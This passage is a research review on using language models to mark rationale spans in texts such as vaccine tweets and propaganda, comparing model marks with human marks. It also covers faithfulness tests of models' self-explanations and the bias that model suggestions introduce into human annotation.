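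Rationales with gaps need their own rule, because Semin and colleagues considered only unbroken spans that don't overlap. A model asked for the Country rationale might answer "Russian vaccine", which is sensible but isn't a phrase in the tweet. An exact search would drop this answer, and a looser search might match "Trump vaccine" instead. LogitMatch would prevent the answer, because after "Russian" the model could write only "nor" or close the quote. The prompt should therefore ask for a list of pieces under each label, each quoted separately.

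Overlapping spans are easy to record as quotes but harder to record as tags. Tags can mark a span inside another, as the first table shows, but not spans that cross, such as "Russian nor a Trump" and "Trump vaccine", because the first tag would have to close inside the second. Kmainasi and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that tags cannot represent overlapping spans. Nested tags do need a program written to read them, though, and theirs wasn't.

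### How model marks compare with human marks

*LLMs as Span Annotators* tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest. When marking errors in computer-written reports, the best models agreed with crowd workers about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other. When marking 18 propaganda techniques, the best model's agreement with experts reached a gamma of 0.16, compared with 0.31 between the experts.

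The study's check of its own human reference marks has more lasting value. The researchers judged a sample of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and accepted 49.5% as fully correct. They judged 108 crowd workers' marks on the reports the same way and accepted 45.3%. The accepted model marks, from both the reports and the propaganda texts, shared only 24% of their characters with the human annotators' marks. A low agreement score can therefore come from poor human marks as much as from poor model marks.

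Crowd workers cost about $500 per 1,000 reports, while o3-mini, one of the stronger models, cost $3.60. The saving would be smaller for CAVES, where one annotator's work on 1,000 tweets cost about $34.

Kmainasi and colleagues tested newer models on propaganda and compared them with models trained on spans marked by people. The table shows each system's best F1 for finding spans and naming the propaganda techniques in them.

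| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text marked as one span | 0.082 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions only | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| BERT-type model, trained on the marks | 0.249 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the marks | 0.421 | 0.255 |

The small trained model did much better in Arabic but only slightly better in English. Part of its advantage probably comes from learning the annotators' habits, such as how long a span should be, which are hard to convey in written instructions. The best format also depended on the language. Qwen2.5-7B did better with tags in Arabic (0.421 against 0.374) and with quotes in English (0.255 against 0.173).

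In the fact-checking study, the best models agreed with one set of human marks more closely than the two human sets agreed with each other. DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) reached token F1 scores of 55 and 56 out of 100 against that set, while the two human sets scored 48 against each other. The comparison used only 186 texts. Jarolím and colleagues left out every text on which a model had misquoted, and they warn that these may be the harder ones.

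Unlike these studies, *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) gave the model a label to justify. The task is to decide whether one text follows from another. Qwen2.5-32B received both texts and the correct answer, and only had to find the relevant words. Its marks had an IoU of 69% with manual ones. That figure may be slightly too high, because the project chose the model and prompt from 15 models and 20 prompts by their scores on manually marked data. The project then used models to mark about a million examples.

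*MFTCXplain* (2025) has human rationales for several moral categories per text. One of its scores compares a model's spans with all the human spans and keeps the best match in meaning. If the comparison ignores the categories, it can't detect when a model swaps the rationales for two categories.

### When the model explains its own label

An early paper, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), asked ChatGPT to label first and then explain, and also to explain first and then label. An explanation written after the label can't have caused it, but it can still accurately describe what did.

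In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked models to label a text and name the most important word. They then replaced that word with a placeholder and asked for the label again in a new session. For two Tulu 2 models from 2023, the label changed in only 12% to 25% of cases.

That result is better than it sounds, because one word rarely decides a label. Removing each word in turn from the tweets in the study showed that even the most influential word changed the label in only 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Removing the words the models named changed it in 12% and 13% of cases. Training the models to name the influential words raised those rates to 30% and 26%, but the smaller model got worse on news topics.

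Brandl and Eberle tested four newer open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human marks was 0.12 to 0.17 for Abuse of vulnerability and 0.21 to 0.48 for Excessive overtime. The classifiers trained on forced-labour articles also did badly on Abuse of vulnerability, which has few distinctive words.

To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the chosen words a few at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words the model chose caused the steepest early fall, ahead of masking words marked by people or picked by two methods that calculate each word's influence from inside the model. This comparison favours the model's words and the human marks, because a program first sorted them by their measured effect, while the two calculation methods used their own rankings.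 Masking the model's words in random order had a much weaker effect. The researchers asked for words only when the model's label was correct, so the results don't cover mistaken labels, which people are most likely to contest.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to label a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own label would change. If a model had labelled the vaccine tweet Country, a good edit would replace "Russian". The models then labelled the edited texts. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and more of the larger models' edits fell on words that people had marked.

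In another version, the model first named the key words and then edited them. Its edits became smaller and matched the human marks better, but they changed the label less often. The prompt made the explanations look more human without making them more accurate, much as attention training did for classifiers. The size trend suggests that today's strongest models would do better, but the study didn't test them; all ten of its models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

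*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to editing tests in general because removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a changed label doesn't prove that the deleted word was the reason for the original one. The objection is fair for a single deletion, but researchers can largely answer it by also deleting random words and comparing the results.

Other tests compare what an explanation mentions with what changes the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts something into the text and rewards the model for mentioning the insertion only if it changed the decision. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) measures the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation, so a model can't raise its score by mentioning every word. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether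 an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs. For example, if a model gives "Russian" as its reason for Country, the observer should expect the same label for "I wont take a Chinese vaccine".

### When a model helps the annotators

Human marks are a useful reference because people made them independently of the models under test. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of losing that independence. Crowd workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID and vaccine decisions, with five workers per excerpt. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

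A majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they had. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, though its answers were the same. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 when workers saw the suggestions. Agreement between annotators who see the same suggestions is also no longer evidence of quality, because they may all be agreeing with the model.

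That experiment covered only labels. I would expect suggestions to influence span marking at least as much, because people agree less about which words to mark and so have less reason to reject a plausible suggestion. But Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had annotators review translation errors that a program had already marked, and found little sign that they simply accepted its marks. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. The workers in the New York study were no faster with suggestions, but they also had to rate the suggestions.

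Projects have tried several checks:

- *WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows annotators the model's answer only after they have made their own judgment.
- *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows them two conflicting model answers, so there is no single suggestion to accept.
- *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two annotators check a model's labels and then label without them. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, but the check covered just 40 texts.
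- *LIME-LLM* (2026) had two people verify some of the model-made rationales that it used as reference data.

The first approach is the strongest because it keeps an independent human answer for every text, but it saves the least time. Verification is the weakest because the verifier starts from the model's choice.

For a dataset like CAVES, a model could mark the training tweets while people mark the test tweets without help. Having four annotators mark each of the roughly 2,000 test tweets would cost about $270 at the price Poddar and colleagues paid.
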